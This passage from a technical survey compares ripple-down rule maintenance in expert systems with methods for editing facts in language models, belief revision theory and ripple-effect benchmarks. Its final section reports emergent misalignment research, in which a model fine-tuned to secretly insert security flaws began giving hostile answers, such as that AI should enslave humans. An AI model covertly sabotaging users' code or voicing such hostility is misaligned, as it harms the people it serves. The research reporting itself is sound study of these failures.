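- Rule 41.15, an exception to 25.11: if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15.

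The first half of each rule's name is the number of the case that prompted it, and the second half is a code for the diagnosis. When case 41 arrived, only the first two rules existed, so the program gave diagnosis 11, but the expert wanted 15. The patient differed from the one in case 25 in several ways. For example, she was recorded as sick, and her TSH also had a "borderline" mark. The expert chose sickness as the new rule's condition.

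| Case | T3 and FTI | TSH | Sick | Answer with rule 2.32 | With 25.11 added | With 41.15 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | normal | yes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 | low | high | no | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| 41 | low | high | yes | 32 | 11 | 15 |

The patient in case 2 was also sick, but her TSH was normal, so her case never reached rule 41.15 and her diagnosis did not change. In an ordinary rule base, the rule "if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15" would have fired for her too, unless the expert had written out all the other conditions. Here the rule's position supplies those conditions.

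A new rule can therefore change the answer only in cases where the faulty rule would otherwise have determined it. When Compton and a colleague rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way, they replaced its roughly 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones, and developers could add ten rules an hour instead of two a day.

However, the comparison guarantees only that the new rule won't change the diagnosis for case 25. Suppose rule 25.11 had already given the right answer for a hundred other patients, some of them sick. Rule 41.15 would change the diagnosis for the sick ones, and the comparison with case 25 would not reveal this because that patient was well. Whether the new rule is right for the other patients depends on whether sickness was a medically sound reason for the different diagnosis.

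### Checking against many old cases

A blood test may need several comments, but the simple version gives only one answer per case. Kang and colleagues tested a later version that can give several. It tries all the top-level rules, then the exceptions to each rule that applied, and so on. The last rule to apply on each path gives a conclusion. To remove a wrong conclusion without replacing it, the expert adds a stopping rule, which is an exception with a blank conclusion.

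A new rule at the top level could apply to any case, so a single cornerstone is no longer enough. The expert has to distinguish the new case from every stored case that could reach the rule, apart from those for which its conclusion is also correct. Often no single condition will do this. Kang and colleagues give an example in which letters stand for findings:

- the new case has a, b, c, d and f
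- stored case B has a, c, d, e and f
- stored case C has b, c, d and g

Every finding in the new case also appears in stored case B or C, so no single finding separates it from both. The program first compares the new case with B, and the expert picks b, a finding that B lacks. C still satisfies the rule, so the program compares the new case with C, and the expert picks a, which C lacks. The rule "if a and b" now fits only the new case. The program repeats this step until the rule excludes every stored case that should keep its old answer.

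This need not take long, even with thousands of stored cases, because one well-chosen condition usually excludes many of them at once. In tests on thyroid data, it took an average of only about two to seven comparisons, even though Kang and colleagues put every new rule at the top level, where it had the most cases to exclude. When a program picked conditions at random, no rule needed more than 19 comparisons.

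Kang and colleagues also reran all the cases the system had already handled. Some now got wrong answers, because only cases that had prompted a correction became cornerstones. But the error rate on these old cases stayed well below the rate on new ones.

### PEIRS and Labwizard

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote comments on laboratory tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that a trainee pathologist wrote the rules for PEIRS, which eventually numbered about 2,000. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist then checked them. A programmer helped define the data at the start, but pathologists added the rules without a programmer's help.

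Attaching corrections as exceptions made the rules in PEIRS easy to maintain, but the system went out of use when the hospital installed new information software that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

Some of the people behind PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells a ripple-down program called Labwizard to pathology laboratories. Compton, Peters, Edwards and Lavers (2006) studied its use in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*. Over 29 months, pathologists added more than 16,000 rules while the program processed about six million cases, an average of one rule for every 375 cases. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports. Adding a rule took 77 seconds on average. At that speed, 16,000 rules would take about 340 hours, or 12 hours a month, for what seem to have been 23 knowledge bases.

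These are impressive figures for maintenance, but the researchers held shares in the vendor or worked for it. The 77 seconds also exclude the time a pathologist spends noticing the mistake and deciding which feature of the case explains it. The editing rate counts only the mistakes that a pathologist noticed and chose to correct, and someone who agrees with almost every comment may start to read less carefully. So the study is good evidence that experts could add rules quickly, but weaker evidence that the comments were right.

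Two of the knowledge bases covered the same subfield of pathology, but one had 1,036 rules and the other had 9,307, so the subject alone does not determine how many exceptions a system needs. The rule counts do not show whether the pathologists with the larger knowledge base wanted more detailed comments or wrote narrower rules and repeated themselves more often.

Adding rules seems to have stayed easy over time. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) used the company's activity logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and could do so very quickly whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. In one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and 10 hours or less in later years. XCON, by contrast, had become harder to change as it grew, although it configured computers, which is a different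 kind of task from commenting on blood tests.

### Is patching a poor way to organise knowledge?

Critics can argue that this approach stores the same knowledge in several places, makes the result depend on the order in which cases arrive, and never produces a general understanding of the subject.

The same correction sometimes has to be made in more than one place. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives an example in which one rule concludes "frog" if an animal croaks, and another if it eats flies. A toad that does both needs the same exception under each rule. Commercial versions of Ripple Down Rules let the expert write one patch, which the program copies to the other places where it is needed. This saves the expert time, but the rule base still contains the duplicates.

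The order of cases matters too. In another of Richards's examples, an early rule identifies any animal with black spots as a leopard. When a spotted toad turns up, this rule needs an exception. If the toad had come first, the expert would probably have written a more careful leopard rule, and the exception would have been unnecessary.

Researchers have used simulated experts to find out how serious these problems are, because it would be too expensive to have many real experts build the same system from cases in different orders. Kang and colleagues ran Induct, the program that derives rules from examples, on a complete set of cases. The resulting rules took the place of the expert, supplying both the right answers and suitable conditions. The researchers built ripple-down systems for thyroid diagnosis and for positions in chess and noughts and crosses, using nine random orders of the cases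 for each.

The finished systems made about as many errors on new cases as rules that Induct derived directly, although Induct was slightly better once it had seen many cases. The order of cases mattered less in the version with many cornerstones than in the simple one. Induct always produced smaller rule sets, but it is unusually good at this. In earlier tests, ripple-down systems were about the same size as those from C4.5, a standard learning program. The repetition therefore makes the systems somewhat larger without causing many extra errors. A simulated expert can only repeat patterns in its data, so these results do not show how well people would do.

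Compton and Cao (2006), in *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts*, defined a simulated expert's skill by how often it made two kinds of mistake. A "good" expert's rule had a 20% chance of covering a case it should exclude and a 20% chance of excluding a case it should cover. For an "average" expert, both figures were 30%. Each expert corrected a system while the system worked through 100,000 cases with 20 possible answers.

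Checking new rules against cornerstone cases greatly reduced the number of cases that needed correction when the expert was average, but made little difference when the expert was good. The expert had to write more rules in each session, but Compton and Cao argue that the number of sessions is a better measure of effort, since a rule takes only about a minute. If this result holds for people, a maintenance team should rely on the check most when its members are inexperienced or the subject is hard.

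Compton and Cao's second experiment gives some support to the complaint about general understanding. They used 25 possible answers and, in one version, told the system that these formed five groups of five. The average expert then needed clearly fewer sessions, but a "bad" expert, with error rates of 40%, did not benefit. So knowing the general structure of a field can save work if the expert can apply it reliably. Compton and Cao did not expect their simple model to predict results for a real system.

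Richards describes later software that derives a hierarchy of concepts from a finished set of ripple-down rules, so maintainers can look for general patterns after the patching is done. A ripple-down rule set also stores each rule with the case that prompted it, a record that ordinary rule bases often lose. A maintainer does not have to guess which patient was behind a condition, as they would with the 19 conditions of rule 21200 in the thyroid file.

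### SERAC: learning which questions an edit covers

SERAC (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*) stores edits, such as the question "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". Its trained scope classifier estimates the probability that each edit applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second network answers using that edit.

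The classifier learned from pairs of edits and questions, each labelled by whether the edit should affect the answer. Whoever assembles these pairs therefore decides in advance what "scope" means for all edits, whereas a pathologist using Labwizard decides the scope of each correction separately.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this method, SERAC, by making ten edits at a time to a question-answering model. On difficult questions, which were rephrased or required some reasoning (such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"), SERAC gave the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the next best method and 32% for fine-tuning. It changed only 3% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The order of edits does not matter, because SERAC adds each one to a list.

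SERAC uses a classifier to decide whether an edit applies to a question and a second network to work out the new answer, so Mitchell and colleagues could see which step caused the remaining errors. Deciding whether an edit applied was the harder step. On questions that required reasoning, the classifier recognised only 85.5% as within the edit's scope, while the second network was right 98.7% of the time when it had the relevant edit.

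The classifier did worse on a fact-checking task. It correctly left alone 99% of unrelated claims, but only 71% of claims that shared a subject with an edit but were not settled by it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that numbers were part of the problem. The sentence "There have been 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States" is very similar to the same sentence with 111,000, but an edit about one may not apply to the other. A rule could test whether the number was above a limit.

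### GRACE: a radius around each correction

GRACE has no separate classifier. It attaches a list of corrections to one layer of the model and compares each prompt's hidden vector with the stored ones. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, give each correction three parts:

- a key, the hidden vector of the prompt that the model got wrong
- a value, which replaces the layer's output and leads to the right answer
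- a radius, which sets how close another prompt must be to count as the same problem

If a prompt's vector lies within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE uses that key's value. Otherwise the layer works as usual. When the model makes another mistake, GRACE adds a new key if the prompt is far from all the existing ones. If the prompt is close to a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to include it. If the prompt is close to a key with a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

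This last step does a similar job to the comparison with a cornerstone case, since it keeps a new correction from overriding an old one. But it can also undo an earlier correction. Suppose that the default radius is 1 and all the prompts lie along a line:

| Position of the mistake | Right answer | What GRACE does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | adds a key at 0 with radius 1 |
| 1.5 | X | enlarges the radius of the key at 0 to 2 |
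| 2.4 | Y | adds a key at 2.4 and sets both radii to 1.2 |

The prompt at 1.5 is now outside the first key's radius and inside the new key's, so it gets the answer Y, although GRACE had corrected it to X one step earlier. GRACE did not store this prompt when it enlarged the first key's radius, so it cannot check whether the new edit changes the prompt's answer. A ripple-down system would have stored the prompt if it had led to a new rule, and would have required the expert to give a reason for treating the two cases differently. GRACE puts the boundary halfway between the two keys, whether or not anything meaningful changes there.

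In Hartvigsen and colleagues' own tests, GRACE kept most of its corrections. After 1,000 edits, a small question-answering model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72 before editing. Retraining the model on all the edits so far gave 0.99 on the edited questions but only 0.27 on the original test. GRACE needed 137 keys for the 1,000 edits, because many of the edited questions were rephrasings with the same answer. It needed 1,341 keys to replace 1,392 false sentences in biographies, each of which had a different answer.

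The initial radius has a large effect on these results. A larger radius covers more rephrasings but also interferes with more unrelated prompts. The best radius depends on the layer, since some layers place questions with the same meaning closer together than others do.

### WISE and INLAY

WISE, from 2024, trains its corrections into a separate set of weights, called a side memory, and determines for each prompt whether to use it. INLAY, which Singh developed in 2026, stores edits in a table where each row contains a numerical summary of a question and the words of its answer. For each new question, INLAY finds the most similar row and applies up to three tests. The question must be similar enough to the stored one, it must match that row clearly better than any other, and it must ask about both the same subject and the same relation, such as a person's employer. If the question passes,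 INLAY raises the probability of each word of the stored answer in turn. Otherwise, the model's output is exactly what it would have been without any edits.

Singh tested these methods on false statements compiled by Meng and colleagues, making one edit at a time.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | GRACE | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-J | WISE | 100% | 44% | 100% |
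| GPT-J | INLAY | 100% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRACE | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INLAY | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | GRACE | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | WISE | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | INLAY | 100% | 89% | 83% |

WISE almost never changes an answer it should leave alone, but on two of the three models it misses more than half of the rephrasings. INLAY recognises most rephrasings but also changes about one in six answers about neighbouring subjects, even with only one edit in its table.

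GRACE's poor scores may not reflect the method fairly. Singh attributes them to its radius, which rarely covers a rephrasing. That would account for the low generality but not for the score of zero on the edited prompts themselves, which should be at distance zero from their own keys. Some detail of the software or the scoring may be responsible.

INLAY performs worst on questions that mention an edited subject but ask for a different fact about it. On a benchmark that includes such questions, GPT-J answered 17% of them correctly before editing and 5% with INLAY. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 37% to 17%. INLAY's test for the relation was meant to prevent this, but Singh later found that a programming error had left it switched off in the benchmark runs. Fixing the error hardly changed the overall scores. In a separate trial, the test reduced the share of unwanted activations only from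 97% to 67%.

### A test in which refusing never helps

In August 2026 Singh reported that some common benchmarks cannot measure the decision all these methods depend on. Singh had INLAY try each of its possible actions on 1,689 questions from three sets: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from the stored evidence, or ignoring the edits and letting the model answer unaided. From the results, Singh could calculate the score of a perfect scope classifier, one that chose a successful action whenever there was one.

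The perfect classifier scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed policy of reciting the answer where possible and otherwise reasoning from the evidence. Ignoring the edits worked for only 19 questions, and another action also worked for each of those.

This happened because every question was about a fact that someone had edited. The benchmarks count the new, usually false answer as correct, so a model that relies on its original knowledge will almost always be marked wrong. A method loses no points by applying an edit to every question and can only lose points by withholding one. Testing rule 41.15 only on patients who should get diagnosis 15 would have the same flaw.

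To check this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for about half of the questions, chosen at random, so that there was sometimes a reason not to use an edit. The perfect classifier then beat the fixed policy by 4.2 percentage points. For 52 questions, using no edit was the only action that worked. Singh describes this as an artificial test that does not show how much a good classifier would help in real use, where most questions would probably be unrelated to any edit.

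Singh goes too far in applying the conclusion to every method descended from SERAC. Mitchell and colleagues included questions that were close to an edit but outside its scope, and the 71% result on claims about the same subject came from these questions. Singh's own locality scores also come from prompts to which the edit should not apply. The criticism holds for scores based only on questions about edited facts. A developer comparing external editors should therefore look for results on questions close to an edit but outside its scope, and give little weight to a high score reported without them.

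The experiments also showed why a stricter threshold may not help. When Singh raised INLAY's confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97, none of its decisions changed, because its wrong matches already had confidence scores above 0.97.

### Readable conditions and learned similarity

Storing corrections as exceptions works for networks as well as for rules. The original weights stay the same, so the damage that builds up after repeated ROME edits cannot occur. The hard part is deciding when an exception applies. Anyone who reads rule 41.15 and the rules above it can see that 41.15 covers sick patients with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. But SERAC's classifier gives a probability and GRACE measures a distance, and neither comes with a reason that a maintainer could dispute.

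Part of the difference is in the data. A thyroid case reached the program as a form with 32 entries, and another program had already converted most of the laboratory readings to terms such as "high" and "low". The expert only had to choose among these entries. A question to a language model has no such form, and people can ask the same thing in countless ways. The same problem arose when the thyroid rules were used to search doctors' notes, because they had to allow for misspellings like "guaves".

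Written conditions can still work for text in a narrow field. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and two statistical methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the examples. The rules did much better than the statistical methods on addresses from all over India, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like. A developer whose edits concern one company's products might be able to define a similar set of entries, such as product, property and date, and write conditions for them. This would be much harder for a general chatbot.

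A rule can have readable conditions and still apply to cases it shouldn't. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* tested a warning for cases unlike those a rule had handled before. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values in earlier cases and flagged a new case for checking if any of its values fell outside that record. When researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error but were unnecessary on about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, they caught many but not all errors. The method resembles GRACE's radius, except that the warning identifies the unusual value and leaves the decision to a person.

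Developers could adopt the check against cornerstone cases almost unchanged. SERAC already stores the question behind each edit, and developers using GRACE or INLAY could keep a copy of it. After adding a new edit, they could ask all the earlier questions again, along with a few similar questions that the edits should not affect. Repairing a failure would be harder. A pathologist can add one condition that separates two cases and leave every other rule alone. With SERAC, a developer would have to raise the threshold or retrain the classifier, which could change the scope of every other edit. With GRACE, a developer can shrink the radius of a single key, but this excludes every prompt beyond the new distance, including rephrasings the correction should still cover.

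## How are the consequences of a correction traced?

A correction can be too narrow. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it identifies the British prime minister as Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson. The edit is incomplete unless the model's answer also changes when someone asks who is married to the prime minister.

A program that stored its conclusions and reused them had to find everything it had derived from a fact that turned out to be wrong. Rule-based programs often avoided this problem because they stored so little. R1 worked everything out again for each order, so a corrected rule affected all the conclusions that followed from it.

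### A record of reasons

In 1979 Jon Doyle developed a truth maintenance system, a component that stores the reasons for each of a program's beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains how the system works and answers its critics.

Each reason, or justification, names a conclusion and two lists of other beliefs. The program accepts the conclusion if it accepts everything on the first list and nothing on the second. The second list lets the program make assumptions. For example, it can assume that a patient is not pregnant as long as it has no evidence that she is. If both lists are empty, the conclusion is a premise and needs no further support.

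The thyroid rules inferred pregnancy from the code of the ward that requested a test. Suppose a program with a truth maintenance system does the same and holds four beliefs about a patient:

| Belief | Justifications | At first | Ward code wrong | Doctor's note wrong too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The request came from the maternity unit | ward code on the form | held | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| 2. The patient is pregnant | belief 1; doctor's note | held | held | withdrawn |
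| 3. The normal ranges for pregnancy apply | belief 2 | held | held | withdrawn |
| 4. The report should go to the maternity unit | belief 1 | held | withdrawn | withdrawn |

When a clerk finds that the ward code was wrong, the program withdraws belief 1 and also belief 4, which rested on belief 1 alone. Belief 2 stays because the doctor's note supports it independently, and belief 3 stays with it. If the note then turns out to be about another patient, belief 2 loses its last justification, and the program withdraws beliefs 2 and 3. The program tracks these dependencies, so nobody has to remember that the choice of normal range once depended on a ward code.

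Doyle's system keeps a belief only if a chain of justifications leads back from it to premises without going in a circle. Counting justifications would not be enough. If the program had also recorded belief 3 as a reason for belief 2, each would support the other, and both would remain after all the real evidence was gone.

The system doesn't represent what the beliefs mean, so the main program must mark which ones represent a contradiction. The system then searches for an assumption behind the contradiction to withdraw. If the contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, the system leaves it in place. Tracing consequences takes fairly little computation when no justification uses the second list. The time then grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and is usually much less. With assumptions, the time can grow exponentially.

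The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that it was "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He argued that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would remain justified without any records. He preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant someone should be to give them up. Doyle replied that if such a ranking contained the same information as the reasons, it would take about as much work to keep up to date. Gärdenfors's objection also suits everyday belief better than maintenance, since XCON's maintainers, for example, withdrew things all the time.

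### Charts of rules

Doyle's records connect the beliefs of a running program, but a maintainer about to change a rule needs to know which other rules use its conclusion. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program that looked for errors in rule bases built with the Lockheed Expert System and produced a chart of the dependencies among the rules and between the rules and the system's goals.

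In the earlier example of the infection and treatment rules, a chart like this would have shown the maintainer that strengthening the conclusion about infection could affect treatment. The maintainer would still have had to judge whether the new advice was right. A chart also covers only what is in the rules, so it would have left out the medical reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

### Why logic does not pick one revision

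Even a complete record of reasons does not always settle which belief to give up. Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson addressed this problem in 1985 with a theory of belief revision called AGM, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, together with everything that follows from them logically. It defines three operations. Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p, contraction (K ÷ p) removes one, and revision (K \* p) adds one while keeping the whole set consistent. Revision combines the other two:

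K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In other words, first remove the belief that p is false, then add p.

The guiding principle is minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary, but there may be several ways to do this. Suppose a program contains two statements, that an order includes a tape drive and that it includes a second disk drive. If a maintainer wants the program to stop concluding that the order includes both, removing either statement is enough, and logic gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

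AGM therefore adds a choice that does not come from logic. A selection function picks the best of the largest sets of beliefs that could remain, and AGM keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen sets share. Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs, which he called epistemic entrenchment, is one way to guide the choice, and it would usually place a law of nature above a single observation. Someone still has to supply the ranking, and the right one depends on the subject. In the earlier example, a maintainer might keep whichever item appears on the customer's signed order.

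One consequence of AGM is disputed. If someone removes a belief and later adds it back, everything that went with it returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. According to AGM, the reader should again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel. This mistake would not occur in Doyle's system, because both beliefs would have lost their justifications when the book was discredited.

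### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

A trained network stores neither justifications for its beliefs nor a ranking of them. In 2023, two groups tested whether an edit still has the right consequences.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called RippleEdits. The paper's main example adds an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince's siblings.

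| What they tested | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | yes |
| Facts about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do? | yes |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | yes |
| Other names for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | yes |
| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | no |
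| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | no |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. Even so, three methods of editing weights averaged between 38% and 66% correct across the models. Edited models were nearly always right when a question used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known people and places. GPT-J edited with ROME got 54% of the logical questions right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

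A much simpler method worked better. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, this method beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average.

They also examined 200 wrong answers for each method and model. For ROME on LLaMA, only about a fifth repeated the old answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. In these wrong answers, the edit had usually changed what the model said about the related fact without making it correct.

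*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that require chaining two to four facts, like the one about the prime minister's spouse. The table shows results for GPT-J. To be counted correct, the unedited model had to give the original answers and the edited models had to give the new ones.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions answered | With prompts for step-by-step reasoning |
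|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After a MEMIT edit, the model almost always answered questions about the edited fact correctly. It could rarely use that fact as a step towards another answer, even though it passed if it answered any one of three versions of the question.

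A fault in the test shows how hard consequences are to trace, even for researchers with a database of facts. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 answers in the standard set of 3,000 questions became wrong when a method had access to all the edits at once, because an edit meant for one question changed the correct answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The fault does not affect the results in the table, which come from making the edits for one question at a time.

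### Edits that should replace one another

In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested pairs of edits in which the second should cancel part of the first. For example, the first edit changes Marie's husband to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife to Maurice. The second edit implies that Marie is no longer married to Jacques.

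One experiment made two edits to a model and measured how much the second lowered the probability of the answer it had made outdated. When both edits directly changed the same fact in GPT-J, ROME lowered that probability by 94%. When the edits were linked only by the reverse relation, as with husband and wife, ROME lowered it by less than 0.1%. ROME attaches a fact to its subject, so an edit about the husband barely changes what the model says about the wife. Fine-tuning lowered the probability by 97% even in the reverse case.

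Li and colleagues also made pairs of edits that conflict only because of a third fact. For example, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German. Since Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, they expected the edited model to give German as the play's language. Instead, pairs of ROME edits like these lowered the probability of the connecting fact by an average of 81%. In this example, the connecting fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's.

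They count this as damage, and a developer would probably agree. But giving up Shakespeare's authorship would also remove the contradiction, so a logician could not rule out that change. The expected answer depends on treating the authorship as more entrenched than the play's language. Nothing suggests that ROME compared these options, since its equations contain no term for consistency between facts.

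### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer weight editors are better at making an edit, but not much better at producing its consequences. He et al. tested whether edited models could handle other names for a subject, reverse relations and conclusions that needed a further step. The models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length before answering. They compared AlphaEdit with adding the relevant facts to the prompt.

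| Model | Method | Edit success | Implied conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 69% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | facts added as text | 84% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AlphaEdit | 46% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | facts added as text | 90% | 45% |

Both models scored about 4% on implied conclusions before editing, so AlphaEdit added only a few points. The reasoning model received 100 edits and the other received the whole dataset, so their scores are not directly comparable. Both models are small by current standards.

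Reasoning could even undo an edit. In one case, the edit gave Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model began with "Dagobert", wrote "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I. He et al. describe this as a return to outdated knowledge, but in Greek myth the father is Oedipus, so the final answer matched neither the old answer nor the edit.

In another case, the edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model wrote that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules and that the star was therefore in Hercules. This invented fact made the edited word consistent with the old answer. A test that checked only the first few words of the response would have counted the edit as a success.

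Part of the difficulty comes from the order in which a network calculates. If a question needs the edited fact as its second step, the model may not identify the subject of that fact until after the layer that ROME edited, too late for the edit to have any effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this the "hopping-too-late" problem and responds by writing the same fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, which implies an increase from about 16% to 32%. Most answers were still wrong, and the experiments covered only one edited fact at a time.

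Adding facts as text works better for much the same reason that R1 had little need of truth maintenance. The model derives the conclusion when someone asks the question, so there is less need to find and change a stored one. This can still fail if the model has memorised the old conclusion separately and uses that instead of the text.

### Does every edit have a right outcome?

These tests require someone to know which other answers should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that often nobody knows this. They list 12 problems, several of which are familiar from AGM.

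Even a small edit to a model can leave many possibilities open. If a developer edits a model to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both men could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where they live now. Stranger edits are worse. If the Moon were made of cheese, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it.

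Many consequences of a correction are also probabilistic. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The right change depends on the probabilities the model assigns to other claims, which developers seldom check. It also depends on the source of the new claim, which editing requests usually don't include.

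The argument is strongest for the false statements that researchers often use in tests. Maintainers mostly want to record real changes, whose consequences are already facts. If a prime minister moves house, for example, a developer can find out the new address. Until someone does, the model should express uncertainty instead of keeping the old address or guessing a new one. A single edited sentence is therefore often an incomplete instruction.

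It does not excuse the poor results, however, as Hase and colleagues themselves showed with an experiment in which every edit had a defined outcome. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch on sentences about an invented world, with 100,000 facts to memorise. Some facts made others more likely, so that where a person was educated, for example, affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same sentences, calculated what a rational reader should believe after each edit.

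To find the probability of an occupation, this model considers every place the person might have studied:

p(occupation) = sum over schools of p(occupation given school) × p(school)

Suppose that 60% of people from one school become architects, compared with 2% from another. If we are 95% sure that someone went to the first school and 5% sure that they went to the second, the chance that they are an architect is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%. If an edit makes us 95% sure that they went to the second school instead, the chance falls to about 5%.

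The edited language model did not make this kind of adjustment. It gave the new answer on 100% of the edited prompts, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, it was right only 1% of the time. It often failed even to affirm that the sentence it had just learned "is true".

The small model had also broken basic rules of logic before any editing, so the experiment does not show how a larger one would behave. Hase and colleagues used a simple form of fine-tuning and acknowledge that a more capable model might do better. Still, a vague question cannot explain the 1%, because the statistical model had calculated the right answer in advance.

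### Emergent misalignment

Factual edits tend to change too little, but training on behaviour can change too much, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

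On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. One of its claims was that AI should enslave humans, although its training data had contained nothing about enslaving anyone.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the change. The change depended on whether the examples showed an assistant secretly harming a user or doing what the user had openly asked for.

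Later work offers two compatible explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally bad characters in the model's training text. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the insecure code made the model act more like a certain kind of character, who would also give bad answers to other questions. Hase and colleagues raise a similar problem when they ask whether an edit changes a model's own beliefs or those of one of the many characters it can imitate.

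In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why training did not produce an assistant that only writes bad code. They used models trained to give bad medical advice, and could confine the bad advice to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. For a weight change of a given size, general misbehaviour fitted the training examples better than narrow misbehaviour.

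Minimal change may mean something different in a network. In the AGM theory of belief revision, the size of a change is measured by the beliefs someone gives up, while a maintainer would count the answers that change. A training algorithm adjusts weights, and a small adjustment can alter a model's behavior on every subject.

The contrast with factual edits needs some caution because the methods differ. ROME changes one fact in one layer, while Betley and colleagues trained on thousands of similar examples. A fairer comparison would use the same method for both.

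### Reasons without a record

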